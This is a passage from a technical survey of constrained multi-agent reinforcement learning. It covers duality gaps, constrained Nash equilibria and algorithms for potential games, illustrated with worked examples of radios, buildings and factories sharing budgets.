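Lagrange multipliers can leave a duality gap even when the feasible set is convex. In the two-agent example with rewards 3, 2, 2 and 4, we can replace the constraint with a power budget in which each use of action 2 takes one unit and the expected total may be at most 1, so $p+q\le1$. Independent agents then do best by always choosing action 1, for a reward of 3. The dual function becomes $\max\{3+\lambda,\ 4-\lambda\}$, whose minimum is 3.5 at $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The duality gap is 0.5, which is larger than before. It remains because the reward still contains the product $pq$. If rewards, like the constraint, add up over agents, the gap disappears. The problem is then a single linear program in $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and its solution consists of one independent policy per agent.

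The additive budget restores the link between equal multipliers and variational equilibria. Here, every point on the line $p+q=1$ with both probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 is an equilibrium. The two multipliers are $3q-1$ and $3p-1$, which are equal only at $p=q=\tfrac12$. That point is also a variational equilibrium, as Rosen's theory predicts for a convex shared constraint. The method missed the corresponding point under the collision constraint.

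### Agents that see only themselves

Altman and colleagues proved in 2008 that these games have stationary constrained Nash equilibria when the agents interact only through their costs, which may multiply as well as add. Each agent observes its own current and past states and its own past actions, but not the others' states or actions. It also doesn't observe its own costs, because it could use them to infer what the others are doing. For instance, a phone could use its data rate to estimate how much interference other phones were causing. Real phones do measure their data rates, so the model leaves out information that agents often have.

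The proof needs the stronger form of the Slater condition, in which each agent has a single fallback policy that leaves slack in its constraint whatever the other agents do. A phone with its own power limit has such a policy, but the radios that share a generator do not. If radio 2 always transmits, radio 1 can bring the total down only to 1, which leaves no slack. With $n$ radios, the condition holds only if the generator can supply more than $n-1$ units, which is almost enough for all of them to transmit at once.

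Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the shared cost is additive and some joint policy is feasible. The theorem applies because the feasible set is then convex and each agent's long-run reward is linear in its own occupancy measure.

Neither theorem finds the equilibrium. Singh and Hemachandra, in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, turn the search into one optimisation problem. Against fixed opponents, each agent's best response solves a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual program gives an upper bound $D_i$ on what agent $i$ could earn by a permitted deviation. Written for rewards, their program is

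$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i\big(D_i-V_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)$$

over all occupancy measures that meet every bound and all feasible dual solutions. No term can be negative. The sum is zero exactly when every agent already earns as much as it could by deviating, so the equilibria are the solutions with value zero.

In the game of the driver and the warden with a bound of 0.1 tickets, the dual variables are the driver's multiplier $\delta$ and two numbers $v_1,v_2\ge0$. The program minimises

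$$\big(v_1+0.1\,\delta-p\big)+\big(v_2-q(p-\tfrac12)\big)$$

subject to $pq\le0.1$, $\delta\ge0$, $v_1\ge1-\delta q$ and $v_2\ge p-\tfrac12$. At the equilibrium $p=\tfrac12$, $q=0.2$, setting $\delta=5$ and $v_1=v_2=0$ makes both brackets zero. If the warden always inspects and the driver uses the bus lane 10% of the time, the lowest value is 0.4, which is what the warden would gain by staying away. A solver that stops at a small positive value ε has still found an ε-equilibrium, since no agent's possible gain can exceed the sum.

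The program isn't convex, so a general-purpose solver may stop at a local minimum with a large value. With two agents whose constraints don't depend on each other, the program is quadratic, and Singh and Hemachandra point to an algorithm that solves such programs in finitely many steps. If the two agents are also opposed, the program splits into two linear programs.

The numerical example for separate dynamics has two agents with two states each. The solver reaches a value of zero, so the result is an equilibrium, but both cost multipliers are zero. The same policies would therefore be an equilibrium without any bounds, so the example does not test how well the method handles constraints that affect the equilibrium.

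No method can be fast in all these games, because they include every ordinary one-shot game, where each agent has a single state and so trivially separate dynamics. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, therefore proves a weaker guarantee for general rewards, in games without cost bounds. Each agent sees only its own state and the rewards it receives, and updates after every step. Its average regret against any fixed policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, which makes the history of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The learning time depends on how long each agent takes to explore its own states, not on the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. To reach a stationary approximate Nash equilibrium, Etesami also assumes a stability condition on the rewards.

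### Two opposed agents who share a budget

The problem is much easier when the two agents have opposed interests. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding and colleagues (2023), gives a learning algorithm for two agents with separate dynamics. Agent 1 tries to minimise a common reward and agent 2 tries to maximise it. They play $T$ episodes of $L$ steps each, and each state can occur at only one step of the episode.

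Neither agent knows its transition probabilities. The reward function $r^t$ may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as if an adversary chose it. The cost functions, $g^t$ for agent 1 and $h^t$ for agent 2, may also vary, but only as random draws with fixed means $g$ and $h$. This restriction is necessary because, by a known result restated in the paper, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than $T$ when an adversary also chooses the costs, even if the opponent never changes policy.

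Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the agents' occupancy measures, and write $\langle q_1,g\rangle$ for agent 1's expected cost. The expected reward is

$$\langle q_1\cdot q_2,\ r\rangle=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\ \sum_{x,a,y,b}q_1(x,a)\,q_2(y,b)\,r(x,y,a,b),$$

where $(x,a)$ and $(y,b)$ are the two agents' states and actions at step $\ell$. Because the sum runs step by step, the product formula is exact here. The game is then the saddle-point problem

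$$\min_{q_1}\ \max_{q_2}\ \sum_{t}\langle q_1\cdot q_2,\ r^t\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle q_1,g\rangle+\langle q_2,h\rangle\le b .$$

The reward is linear in each agent's measure, and the shared budget is additive. The paper assumes that some joint policy stays strictly below the budget. This assumption is weaker than the Slater condition for games. Two radios that share a generator satisfy it because both can stay silent.

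An ordinary Lagrangian would not work in this game. Adding $\lambda$ times the excess cost to the reward penalises the agent who minimises but pays the agent who maximises for breaking the budget. Ding and colleagues therefore use two penalty terms with opposite signs, so that both agents lose when they use more. After each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates agent 1's occupancy measure by solving

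$$q_1^t=\arg\min_{q_1}\ V\langle q_1\cdot q_2^{t-1},\,r^{t-1}\rangle+\lambda^{t-1}\langle q_1,g^{t-1}\rangle+\tfrac1\eta D(q_1\,\|\,\tilde q_1^{\,t-1}).$$

2. It updates agent 2's measure in the same way, with the signs reversed.
3. It updates the common multiplier:

$$\lambda^t=\big[\lambda^{t-1}+\langle q_1^t,g^{t-1}\rangle+\langle q_2^t,h^{t-1}\rangle-b\big]_+ .$$

The distance term $D$, a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the new measure close to the previous one. This kind of update is called mirror descent. The tilde means the algorithm first mixes a little uniform behaviour into the old measure, which prevents $D$ from becoming infinite and adds some exploration. The number $V$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the budget.

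The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it minimises over every occupancy measure that is possible under some plausible transition probabilities. Transition probabilities are plausible if they are close to the frequencies observed so far, within a margin that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. The update is optimistic because it picks the most favourable occupancy measure in this set. If the optimism is wrong, the agent visits the states concerned and improves its estimates.

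With high probability, regret and violation over $T$ episodes are both at most of order

$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T\,(|A|+|B|)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states and $|A|$ and $|B|$ the numbers of actions. For ten states and four actions per agent and ten steps per episode, the formula gives about $566\sqrt T$. To bring the average violation per episode down to 0.1 takes 32 million episodes, constants aside. The square root of $T$ is the best possible rate.

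Ding and colleagues bound only the weak violation, in which episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. The method's design also leads to early violations, because the theorem sets $V=L\sqrt T$, while the multiplier starts at zero and rises by at most $2L$ per episode. If the correct penalty is one unit of reward per unit of cost, the penalty needs at least $\sqrt T/2$ episodes to reach that level. In a run of a million episodes, the agents give the budget too little weight for at least the first 500.

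Regret compares play with a constrained Nash equilibrium $(q_1^*,q_2^*)$ of the whole sequence of rewards, computed in hindsight:

$$\sum_t\Big(\langle q_1^t\cdot q_2^*,\ r^t\rangle-\langle q_1^*\cdot q_2^t,\ r^t\rangle\Big),$$

where the measures are those that the agents' policies really produce. Each agent's behaviour is tested only against the other's equilibrium policy, which is a lenient test. In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium each chooses heads half the time, and against such an opponent every policy earns 1/2. The regret is therefore zero whatever the agents do, even if both always choose heads and agent 1 could bring the reward from 1 to 0 by switching. A small regret of this kind does not prove that the agents are near an equilibrium. The regret in Etesami's theorem is more demanding because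 it compares each agent with every fixed policy it could have used against the opponents' actual play.

The measure also does not capture how the agents divide the budget. Suppose two rivals use amounts $u_1$ and $u_2$ of a shared budget of 1, and the reward is $(1+u_2-u_1)/2$. Each wants as much of the budget as possible, and every way of splitting it completely is an equilibrium. The regret is zero at all of these equilibria, but the reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the split. Without a shared constraint, all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so neither agent has reason to care which one they reach.

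The algorithm also requires rivals to cooperate in the calculation. Each agent's update uses the other agent's previous occupancy measure and a common multiplier, and both agents learn the full reward and cost functions after every episode. These requirements are reasonable in a simulator that trains both sides, but competing companies would need a third party to run the algorithm.

### A price that each agent carries with it

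When agents with separate dynamics cooperate and their total reward is also a sum of individual rewards, there is no duality gap, but the multiplier alone doesn't determine what each agent should do. Suppose the generator supplies 1.5 units, a transmission by radio 1 is worth 3 and one by radio 2 is worth 2. Radio 1 should always transmit and radio 2 should transmit half the time. The correct multiplier is 2, which makes transmitting and staying silent equally good for radio 2, so training with the multiplier fixed at 2 could produce a policy for radio 2 that always transmits or one that never does.

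Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, make the multiplier part of the agent's state. During training, each agent learns a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i,\lambda_i)$ for a range of multiplier values by maximising its reward minus $\lambda_i$ times its cost. In operation, the multiplier keeps changing with the measured cost, and the policy responds to it. In the example, radio 2 transmits when the multiplier is just below 2 and stops when it is just above. The multiplier alternates between these values, and radio 2 transmits half the time. The constraint holds on average over time, as it does when agents follow the whole sequence of policies from a primal-dual method, but here each agent stores only one policy.

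A central controller could broadcast the price. To do without one, every agent keeps its own copy and adjusts it to its own consumption $\hat c_i$, measured against an equal share of the total bound $b$:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\Big[\lambda_i+\alpha\Big(\hat c_i-\frac bn\Big)\Big]_+,\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\epsilon\big(\lambda_i-\text{average of the neighbours' prices}\big).$$

The second step is called consensus. Without it, each agent would enforce its equal share by itself, so the two radios would each transmit 75% of the time, for a total value of 3.75 instead of 4. Consensus lets the radio with more valuable transmissions use more than its share.

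Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the agents' prices stay close together if the communication network is connected. When the agents average their prices once per update, the disagreement is at most $\rho\,\alpha\sigma/(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma$ measures how much their costs differ and $\rho<1$ is smaller in better-connected networks. They also bound the excess cost, assuming that an agent's consumption changes smoothly with the price and that the average price converges to the right value. An exact best response usually violates the first assumption because consumption jumps at certain prices, as radio 2's does at a price of 2, but a neural network smooths out the jump.

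The second assumption can fail in a simple network. The proof shows that the averaging step preserves a weighted average of the prices, with more weight on agents that have more neighbours. The method therefore controls a weighted average of consumption instead of the total. Suppose three radios form a line, with a budget of 1.5 units. A transmission is worth 3 to each outer radio and 2 to the middle one. The middle radio has half of the total weight because it has two neighbours. If the outer radios always transmit and the middle one never does, the weighted average is exactly the equal share of 0.5, and the average price stops rising. With both step sizes at 0.01, it settles near 2.25 instead of 3. The radios then use 2 units forever, a third more than the budget allows. The error disappears if averaging preserves the plain average, which happens when all agents have the same number of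 neighbours or when any two neighbours give each other's prices the same weight.

The tests simulate buildings with batteries and solar panels that buy power from a grid. Each building minimises its bill, the average total consumption must stay below 27% of peak demand, and a second, local multiplier is meant to ensure that each building eventually meets its own demand. With consensus, the buildings satisfied both requirements. Without it, they met the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely, and the multipliers of the two buildings with double demand rose to the maximum of 15. Only 7 of 414 combinations of fixed values for the two multipliers gave acceptable behaviour.

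In ten runs with seven buildings, the decentralised method cost 0.086% more than a controller with a single global price. Average consumption was about 5% below the limit for both methods, so these runs are weak evidence of how precisely either would meet a binding limit. The average prices also differed considerably, at 1.49 against 2.11, and unequal weights may be part of the reason. The largest test had 1,000 buildings but needed only two policies, trained in 27 minutes, because buildings of the same type share a policy. The proofs do not cover the local multiplier.

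The assumptions exclude every case in which one agent's action changes another's state, reward or contribution to the cost. They allow electric cars that charge from one supply, but not cars that slow each other down in traffic, or robots that carry an object together or might collide. The agents must also share an objective or at least accept the common price, so the method does not apply to rivals.

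### When the two sides have different constraints

For two opposed agents with a known model and a shared additive budget, an equilibrium is easy to compute. Write $f(q_1,q_2)$ for the reward that agent 1 minimises, and $g(q_1)$ and $h(q_2)$ for the expected costs. At a common price $\lambda$, the lowest penalised reward that agent 1 can reach against $q_2$ is $m(q_2,\lambda)=\min_{q}\,[f(q,q_2)+\lambda g(q)]$, and the highest that agent 2 can reach against $q_1$ is $M(q_1,\lambda)=\max_{q}\,[f(q_1,q)-\lambda h(q)]$. Add up what each agent could gain by switching and the value of the unused budget:

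$$\big[f+\lambda g-m\big]+\big[M-f+\lambda h\big]+\lambda\big[b-g-h\big]\;=\;M-m+\lambda b .$$

All three brackets are nonnegative on feasible pairs, and their sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium with a common multiplier. The products of the two agents' variables cancel in the sum, which leaves a convex function because $M$ is a maximum of linear functions and $m$ is a minimum of linear functions. A linear program can minimise this function.

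If the same constraint binds only agent 1, agent 2 is no longer penalized, so the term $\lambda h(q_2)$ in the second bracket disappears. The sum becomes $M-m+\lambda b-\lambda h(q_2)$, where $M$ is evaluated at $\lambda=0$. This sum contains a product of $\lambda$ and agent 2's choice, and is no longer convex.

This difficulty is real, not just the result of a poorly chosen formula. The hardness proof for constrained correlated equilibria uses such a game, in which the agents have opposite rewards and only agent 1 has a constraint, which is to use each action as often as agent 2 does. The costs are additive, yet finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of any two-agent game. If both agents had to respect the constraint, neither could change its strategy alone without violating it, and every pair of matching strategies would be an equilibrium.

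Bernasconi and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2024. Finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-hard for convex-concave objectives when the minimising and maximising sides have different constraints that depend on each other's choices.

A shared constraint helps only if the objective also has this shape. Rewards have this shape as a function of occupancy measures, but not as a function of a neural network's parameters. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in 2021 that with objectives of arbitrary shape and shared linear constraints, it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate local solution, where neither side can improve by making a small permitted change.

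## Potential games: algorithms that reach a constrained Nash equilibrium

Equilibria are much easier to find when a single function records every agent's gains. A Markov game is a potential game if it has a potential function $\Phi$ of the joint policy such that

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;=\;\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and all policies. A constrained Markov potential game, a class that Alatur and colleagues introduced, adds bounds on common costs, $V_{c_j}(\pi)\le b_j$, that all agents share.

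If the agents have the same reward, its value is a potential function. A potential function can also exist when agents have private interests. If each agent in the two-agent example receives an extra 0.5 for choosing action 2, then $3-p-q+3pq+\tfrac12p+\tfrac12q$ is a potential function, because when one agent alone changes its probability of choosing action 2, the function changes by exactly that agent's gain.

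### The highest feasible point of the potential

Let $\pi^*$ maximise $\Phi$ among all feasible joint policies, and suppose that some agent could gain by a permitted deviation. Because the constraints are shared, the new joint policy is feasible too. Its potential is higher than that of $\pi^*$ by exactly the agent's gain, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ maximises $\Phi$. So $\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

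The potential $\Phi$ has a maximiser over the feasible joint policies whenever at least one joint policy is feasible. The feasible set is closed and bounded because expected costs are continuous in the policies. The potential is also continuous, because we can move between any two joint policies by changing one agent's policy at a time, and each step changes $\Phi$ by the change in that agent's value. This proof does not need the Slater condition, so it covers the rescue workers who must turn up together a quarter of the time, although neither can meet that constraint alone.

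The proof needs shared constraints. The game between the two cyclists who each need the other's lamp to be bright has the potential $-(x_1+x_2)$, which is maximized over the feasible set at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. But when each cyclist has to satisfy only their own constraint, the game has no equilibrium.

An equilibrium need not maximise the potential. The two-agent example has a curve of equilibria and two isolated ones, but only the equilibrium in the middle of the curve, with a reward of 3.086, maximises the potential.

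A Markov game may not be a potential game even if each state has a potential function for its rewards. Suppose agent 1 receives a reward in state A and agent 2 receives one in state B, whatever they do, and the next state is A if their actions match and B if they differ. Within each state, actions do not affect rewards, so any constant is a potential function there. Over time, however, agent 1 wants the actions to match and agent 2 wants them to differ, so no potential function can describe both agents' incentives. If actions do not affect the next state, the potentials for the separate states combine into one for the whole game.

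### Finding a feasible policy to start from

The agents can rarely maximise $\Phi$ directly, because they usually don't know it and the feasible set is not convex. The algorithms below instead start from a feasible policy and improve it.

Even a feasible starting policy can be hard to find. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite Witsenhausen's 1986 result that finding one is NP-hard for two agents whose constraints are bilinear, like $pq\le\tfrac12$. The difficulty comes from having several constraints at once. Suppose two agents independently choose action 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and otherwise choose action 2. They may choose action 1 together at most a quarter of the time, action 2 together at most a quarter of the time, and different actions at most half the time. These limits add up to 1, so all three must hold with equality. The only feasible policy is therefore $p=q=\tfrac12$, which a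 search over deterministic policies would miss.

With a single shared constraint, a deterministic policy is enough to satisfy the constraint if any policy can. Alatur and colleagues consider a single controller that chooses joint actions to minimise the expected cost. This decision problem has no constraints, so it has a deterministic solution, and a deterministic joint policy always splits into one policy per agent. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

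A feasible starting point is also easy to find if the Slater condition for games holds and the agents know the model. All agents but one can choose any policies, and the remaining agent solves its own CMDP to bring the costs below their bounds.

The second easy case in the paper is a game with separate dynamics and additive costs. Under the paper's rule, each agent chooses the policy that minimizes its largest contribution to any cost. This works for one constraint but can fail for two. Suppose a radio can send its data in one of two formats. The first uses 0.9 units of power and no bandwidth, and the second uses 0.8 units of each. Another radio always uses 0.5 units of bandwidth, and one unit of each resource is available. Under the rule, the first radio chooses the second format because its largest contribution is smaller. The radios then need 1.3 units of bandwidth, even though the first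 format would have met both limits. A linear program over all the agents' occupancy measures avoids this mistake because additive costs are linear in those measures.

### Coordinate ascent

The algorithm of Alatur and colleagues lets one agent at a time change its policy. It starts from a feasible policy $\pi^0$ in a game with $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a known model. In each round:

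1. Every agent solves the CMDP it faces while the others keep their current policies. The solution must be feasible and within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best.
2. Every agent computes how much it would gain by adopting its solution.
3. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent with that gain adopts its new policy and the others keep their old ones. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

Each adopted change raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total, because replacing the starting policies one agent at a time changes it by at most $H$ per agent. The algorithm therefore stops after at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. At that point, no agent's solution improves on its current policy by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and no permitted policy beats that solution by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the final policy is an ε-equilibrium. Every policy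 adopted along the way is feasible, including the final one. With eight agents, two steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm runs for at most 320 rounds and solves at most 2,560 CMDPs.

In the two-agent example, suppose both agents start by choosing each action half the time, which gives a reward of 2.75 at an expected cost of 1/4. Agent 1's best permitted response is $p=1$, which raises the reward to 3 and the cost to exactly 1/2. Agent 2 could achieve the same gain, so suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by updating agent 1. It then stops at $(1,\tfrac12)$, one end of the curve of equilibria, where the reward is below the 3.086 that the agents could reach together.

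The outcome depends on the starting point and on which agent moves first. From $(0.6,0.6)$ the algorithm stops at $(0.833,0.6)$ with a reward of 3.067, and from $(0.2,0.2)$ it reaches $(0,0)$ in two moves. If the agents also have a private interest in action 2, the tie-breaking rule determines which of them has to limit its use of that action.

The solver in the first step must not exceed the bound even slightly. If it returned $q=0.51$ with $p=1$, the expected cost would be 0.51. Either agent could restore feasibility, but only by giving up reward, so neither would gain by changing its policy and the algorithm would stop at a policy that violates the bound.

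### What it costs to learn the game

If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate both the solutions and the gains. Alatur and colleagues tighten the solver's accuracy to $\varepsilon/4$, run each candidate policy for on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and allow $4nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. The total number of samples depends on how the agents can explore.

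With a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\,\zeta^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions. The Slater constant

$$\zeta=\min_i\ \min_{\pi_{-i}}\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \big(b-V_c(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big)$$

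is the slack that every agent can secure alone, whatever the others do. In the two-agent example it is 1/2. A small $\zeta$ makes learning expensive because a small error in the estimated model can then turn a feasible policy into an infeasible one.

Without a simulator, the agents learn by acting, and every policy they try should already meet the bound. Alatur and colleagues use a solver by Bura and colleagues that explores in this way but has to start from a policy with slack. They therefore assume that against any feasible policies of the others, each agent can obtain a policy that stays below the bound by at least $c$, where $0<c\le\zeta$. The requirement rises to

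$$\frac{n\,|S|^2H^{10}\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^5\,c^2}.$$

A larger $c$ reduces the number of samples but leaves fewer policies that qualify as a safe start. For two agents with four actions each, ten states, ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=c=0.5$, the formulas give about $6\times10^{13}$ samples with a simulator and $6\times10^{18}$ with safe exploration, ignoring constant factors. Both bounds are for a single constraint because the solvers handle only one.

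Besides the grid with two agents, the paper tests coordinate ascent on a congestion game with eight agents and two steps. The agents choose among actions A to D, and each receives the weight of its action times the number of agents who chose it. D has the largest weight, so every agent wants to crowd onto it. If more than half the agents choose the same action in the safe state, the group moves to an unsafe state with much lower rewards, which it can leave only by spreading evenly over the four actions. The game starts in each state with probability 1/2. Crowding in the unsafe state in the first step costs 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5.

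Over 50 runs, the agents' remaining gains fell to zero on average and the expected cost rose from 0 to about 0.5. Agents who started in the safe state first spread out enough to stay there and then all chose D. In the unsafe state, agents split evenly between C and D in the first step, which the paper attributes to the constraint.

However, the bound in this test cannot have had any effect. The cost arises only if the game starts in the unsafe state, which happens half the time, so its expected value can't exceed 0.5 whatever the agents do. The test shows that the method converges, but only the grid test shows that it satisfies a bound that the agents could have violated.

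The congestion game isn't an exact potential game either, although each state has a potential of its own. Suppose agent 1's first action decides whether the group stays in the safe state, and if the group stays, agent 2 will be the last to join the others on D. When agent 2 joins, agent 1 gains one weight of D and agent 2 gains more than seven. An exact potential function would require these gains to be equal, because agent 2's decision would have to change the value of agent 1's action by exactly as much as agent 1's action changes the value of agent 2's decision. The stopping argument therefore doesn't cover this game, and the runs are evidence that coordinate ascent can work even where the argument doesn't apply.

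### Learning without taking turns

Coordinate ascent needs a coordinator to organise the rounds and compare the gains, and rival firms may refuse to have one. Jordan and colleagues let all agents learn at the same time. Each agent sees the common state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost, but not what the others do. The game ends with positive probability after every step.

Their algorithm, iProxCMPG, approximates a sequence of easier problems. Written for rewards, the update is

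$$\pi^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\Phi(\pi)-\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2\ :\ V_c(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2+\beta\le b\Big\}.$$

The squared distance penalizes large policy changes. For a small enough $\eta$, it also outweighs the curvature of $\Phi$ and $V_c$, so each problem is convex and has one solution, even though the original problem is not convex. The squared distance and the margin $\beta$ both tighten the constraint, so every exact solution stays below the bound by at least $\beta$. As the policies settle, the distance shrinks to zero and only the margin still tightens the constraint.

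With $\eta=\tfrac16$, $\beta=0.01$ and distance measured in the probabilities $p$ and $q$, the exact updates in the two-agent example move both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.627, 0.685 and 0.699, and then towards 0.7. The reward there is 3.07, close to the best feasible value and better than the 3 that coordinate ascent finds from the same start. The agents do better because both move a little at a time, so neither uses up all the slack. From $(0.2,0.2)$, the updates lead to $(0,0)$.

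No agent can solve these problems alone, since it knows neither $\Phi$ nor the others' policies. But the slope of $\Phi$ in an agent's own policy equals the slope of that agent's own value, which it can estimate from its own experience. In an inner loop, all agents therefore take small steps simultaneously, with step size $\nu_k$:

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\mathcal P\Big[\pi_i+\nu_k\Big(g_i-\tfrac1\eta(\pi_i-\pi_i^t)\Big)\Big],\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}\ \ \nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi) & \text{if } V_c(\pi)\le b-\beta+\delta_k,\\[2pt] -\nabla_{\pi_i}V_c(\pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

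Here $\mathcal P$ returns the nearest valid policy. The agents follow their reward gradients while the cost is within the tightened bound plus a tolerance $\delta_k$, which shrinks to zero during the loop. When the cost is higher, they all switch to reducing it.

When the loop ends, the agents draw one of the later steps that passed the cost test and adopt their policies from that step. They must all draw the same step, because policies from different steps might not form a constrained Nash equilibrium.

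### What the guarantee covers

With exact gradients, the outer and inner loops each take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations, for a total of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. With gradients estimated from play, the inner loop takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples each, which raises the total to order $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is ten million samples, multiplied by factors that grow with the numbers of agents, states and actions. The bounds hold only if every state the agents can reach has a positive starting probability.

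The theorem assumes that the agents start from a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack, and that a uniform version of the Slater condition holds. This condition requires that, from every policy strictly within the bound, the agents can make a short enough move to a policy that leaves a fixed slack $\zeta$ even after the distance penalty is added to the cost. The two-agent example satisfies the condition for the values above, with $\zeta\approx0.07$.

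Under these assumptions, at least one of the policies $\pi^t$ is an ε-equilibrium, though not necessarily the final one. If the agents use samples, this guarantee holds in expectation. In the proof, the ε-equilibrium occurs at an outer update that barely changes the agents' policies. Each agent observes only the change in its own policy, so the agents would have to communicate to identify the ε-equilibrium.

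The agents may also exceed the cost bound during learning, because they start reducing the cost only after a test shows that it is too high, and that test is noisy when it relies on samples. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running the same algorithm is a form of implicit coordination. The common random draw is another, though the agents could get it from a seed agreed on in advance.

The cost must be identical for all agents, because otherwise some would raise their rewards while others were trying to lower the cost. If the agents have different limits on that cost, they can all adopt the strictest limit, provided they are willing to reveal their limits. Agents with different costs need a new method.

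Two simulations illustrate the algorithm. In the first, two, four or eight factories choose between clean production, with a profit of 2, and dirty production, with a profit of 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 in that state. To keep total output above a minimum, the constraint counts 1 for each clean choice and limits the expected total to 12. The policies settled down and approximately met the constraint.

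In the second, electricity sellers choose how many units, from 0 to 4, to supply to a grid whose demand depends on their past supply and the weather. The expected total supply cannot exceed 16 units. The sellers met this limit on average.

Like the congestion game, the pollution model isn't an exact potential game, although the paper presents it as one. Suppose factory 1 is deciding whether to go dirty whenever the air is clean, and factory 2 whether to do so whenever the air is polluted. If factory 2 always stays clean, factory 1's plan earns it the higher profit in every second step. If factory 2 follows its plan, the air never clears, and factory 1 earns the higher profit only once. So factory 2's plan reduces the extra profit from factory 1's plan, while factory 1's plan increases the extra profit from factory 2's. The tax is the same for both and can't make up the difference. The electricity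 market may have the same problem, because one seller's output changes the demand the others respond to.

### Staying inside the bound

Jordan and Kamgarpour replace the switching rule with a barrier that keeps the agents away from the bound from the beginning. Their method is for potential games of the static kind that their existence theorem covers, with strategies $x_i$ and shared constraints $g_j(x)\le b_j$. These include constrained Markov potential games with one state. All agents update simultaneously by

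$$x_i\leftarrow\mathcal P\Big[x_i+\gamma_t\,\nabla_{x_i}\Big(V_i(x)+\eta\sum_j\log\big(b_j-g_j(x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its bound. Since every agent adds the same barrier to its reward, the game with barriers is still a potential game, with potential $\Phi+\eta\sum_j\log(b_j-g_j)$. Together, the agents' separate updates are therefore equivalent to gradient ascent on this potential.

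An ordinary step could still jump across the barrier, so the step size depends on the smallest remaining slack, $\beta_t=\min_j(b_j-g_j(x^t))$. For $n$ agents and $k$ constraints it is

$$\gamma_t=\min\left\{\frac{\beta_t}{2nL^2},\ \ \frac{1}{M\sqrt n+\dfrac{2\eta Mk}{\beta_t}+\dfrac{4\eta L^2k}{\beta_t^2}}\right\},$$

where $L$ limits how steep the rewards and costs can be and $M$ how quickly their slopes can change. The first term keeps a step from using up more than half of the slack, and the second keeps it short where the barrier bends sharply. All agents observe the same constraint values, so they can compute the same step size without communicating.

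With $\eta=\varepsilon$, some iterate is an ε-equilibrium within order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds. Every iterate is feasible, which iProxCMPG doesn't guarantee. The agents must start strictly inside the feasible region, and near its edge there must always be a direction that moves away from the bound at some minimum rate. Without constraints, the known rate for such games is $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Jordan and Kamgarpour attribute the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ to the short steps near the bound.

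In the two-agent example with $\eta=0.1$, the agents start at $(0.5,0.5)$ and reach $p=q\approx0.658$, while the step size falls from about 0.008 to about 0.0014. At this point each agent could still gain exactly 0.1 by raising its probability to the bound, which shows why $\eta$ has to be as small as the desired $\varepsilon$. The reward is 2.98, slightly less than the agents would earn by always choosing action 1. With $\eta=0.01$, they reach 0.703 and earn 3.076.

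From $(0.2,0.2)$, both agents reduce their probabilities to zero and earn 3. When both agents start with the same probability, the threshold for $\eta=0.1$ is about 0.367. Agents who start below it never reach the better equilibrium, no matter how much $\eta$ is later reduced, because each agent, acting alone, does best by lowering its probability.

Where the method settles near the bound, the barrier acts like a multiplier of $\eta/(b-V_c)$ that is the same for all agents. This multiplier is 1.48 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1.58 for $\eta=0.01$, and approaches 1.586, the common multiplier at the middle of the curve. Because the agents share a multiplier, the method can only settle at normalised equilibria as $\eta$ shrinks. The same is true of the exact proximal updates as $\beta$ shrinks. From a point such as $(1,\tfrac12)$, where coordinate ascent stops, both methods move along the bound towards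 the middle, because a small joint move in that direction raises the reward.

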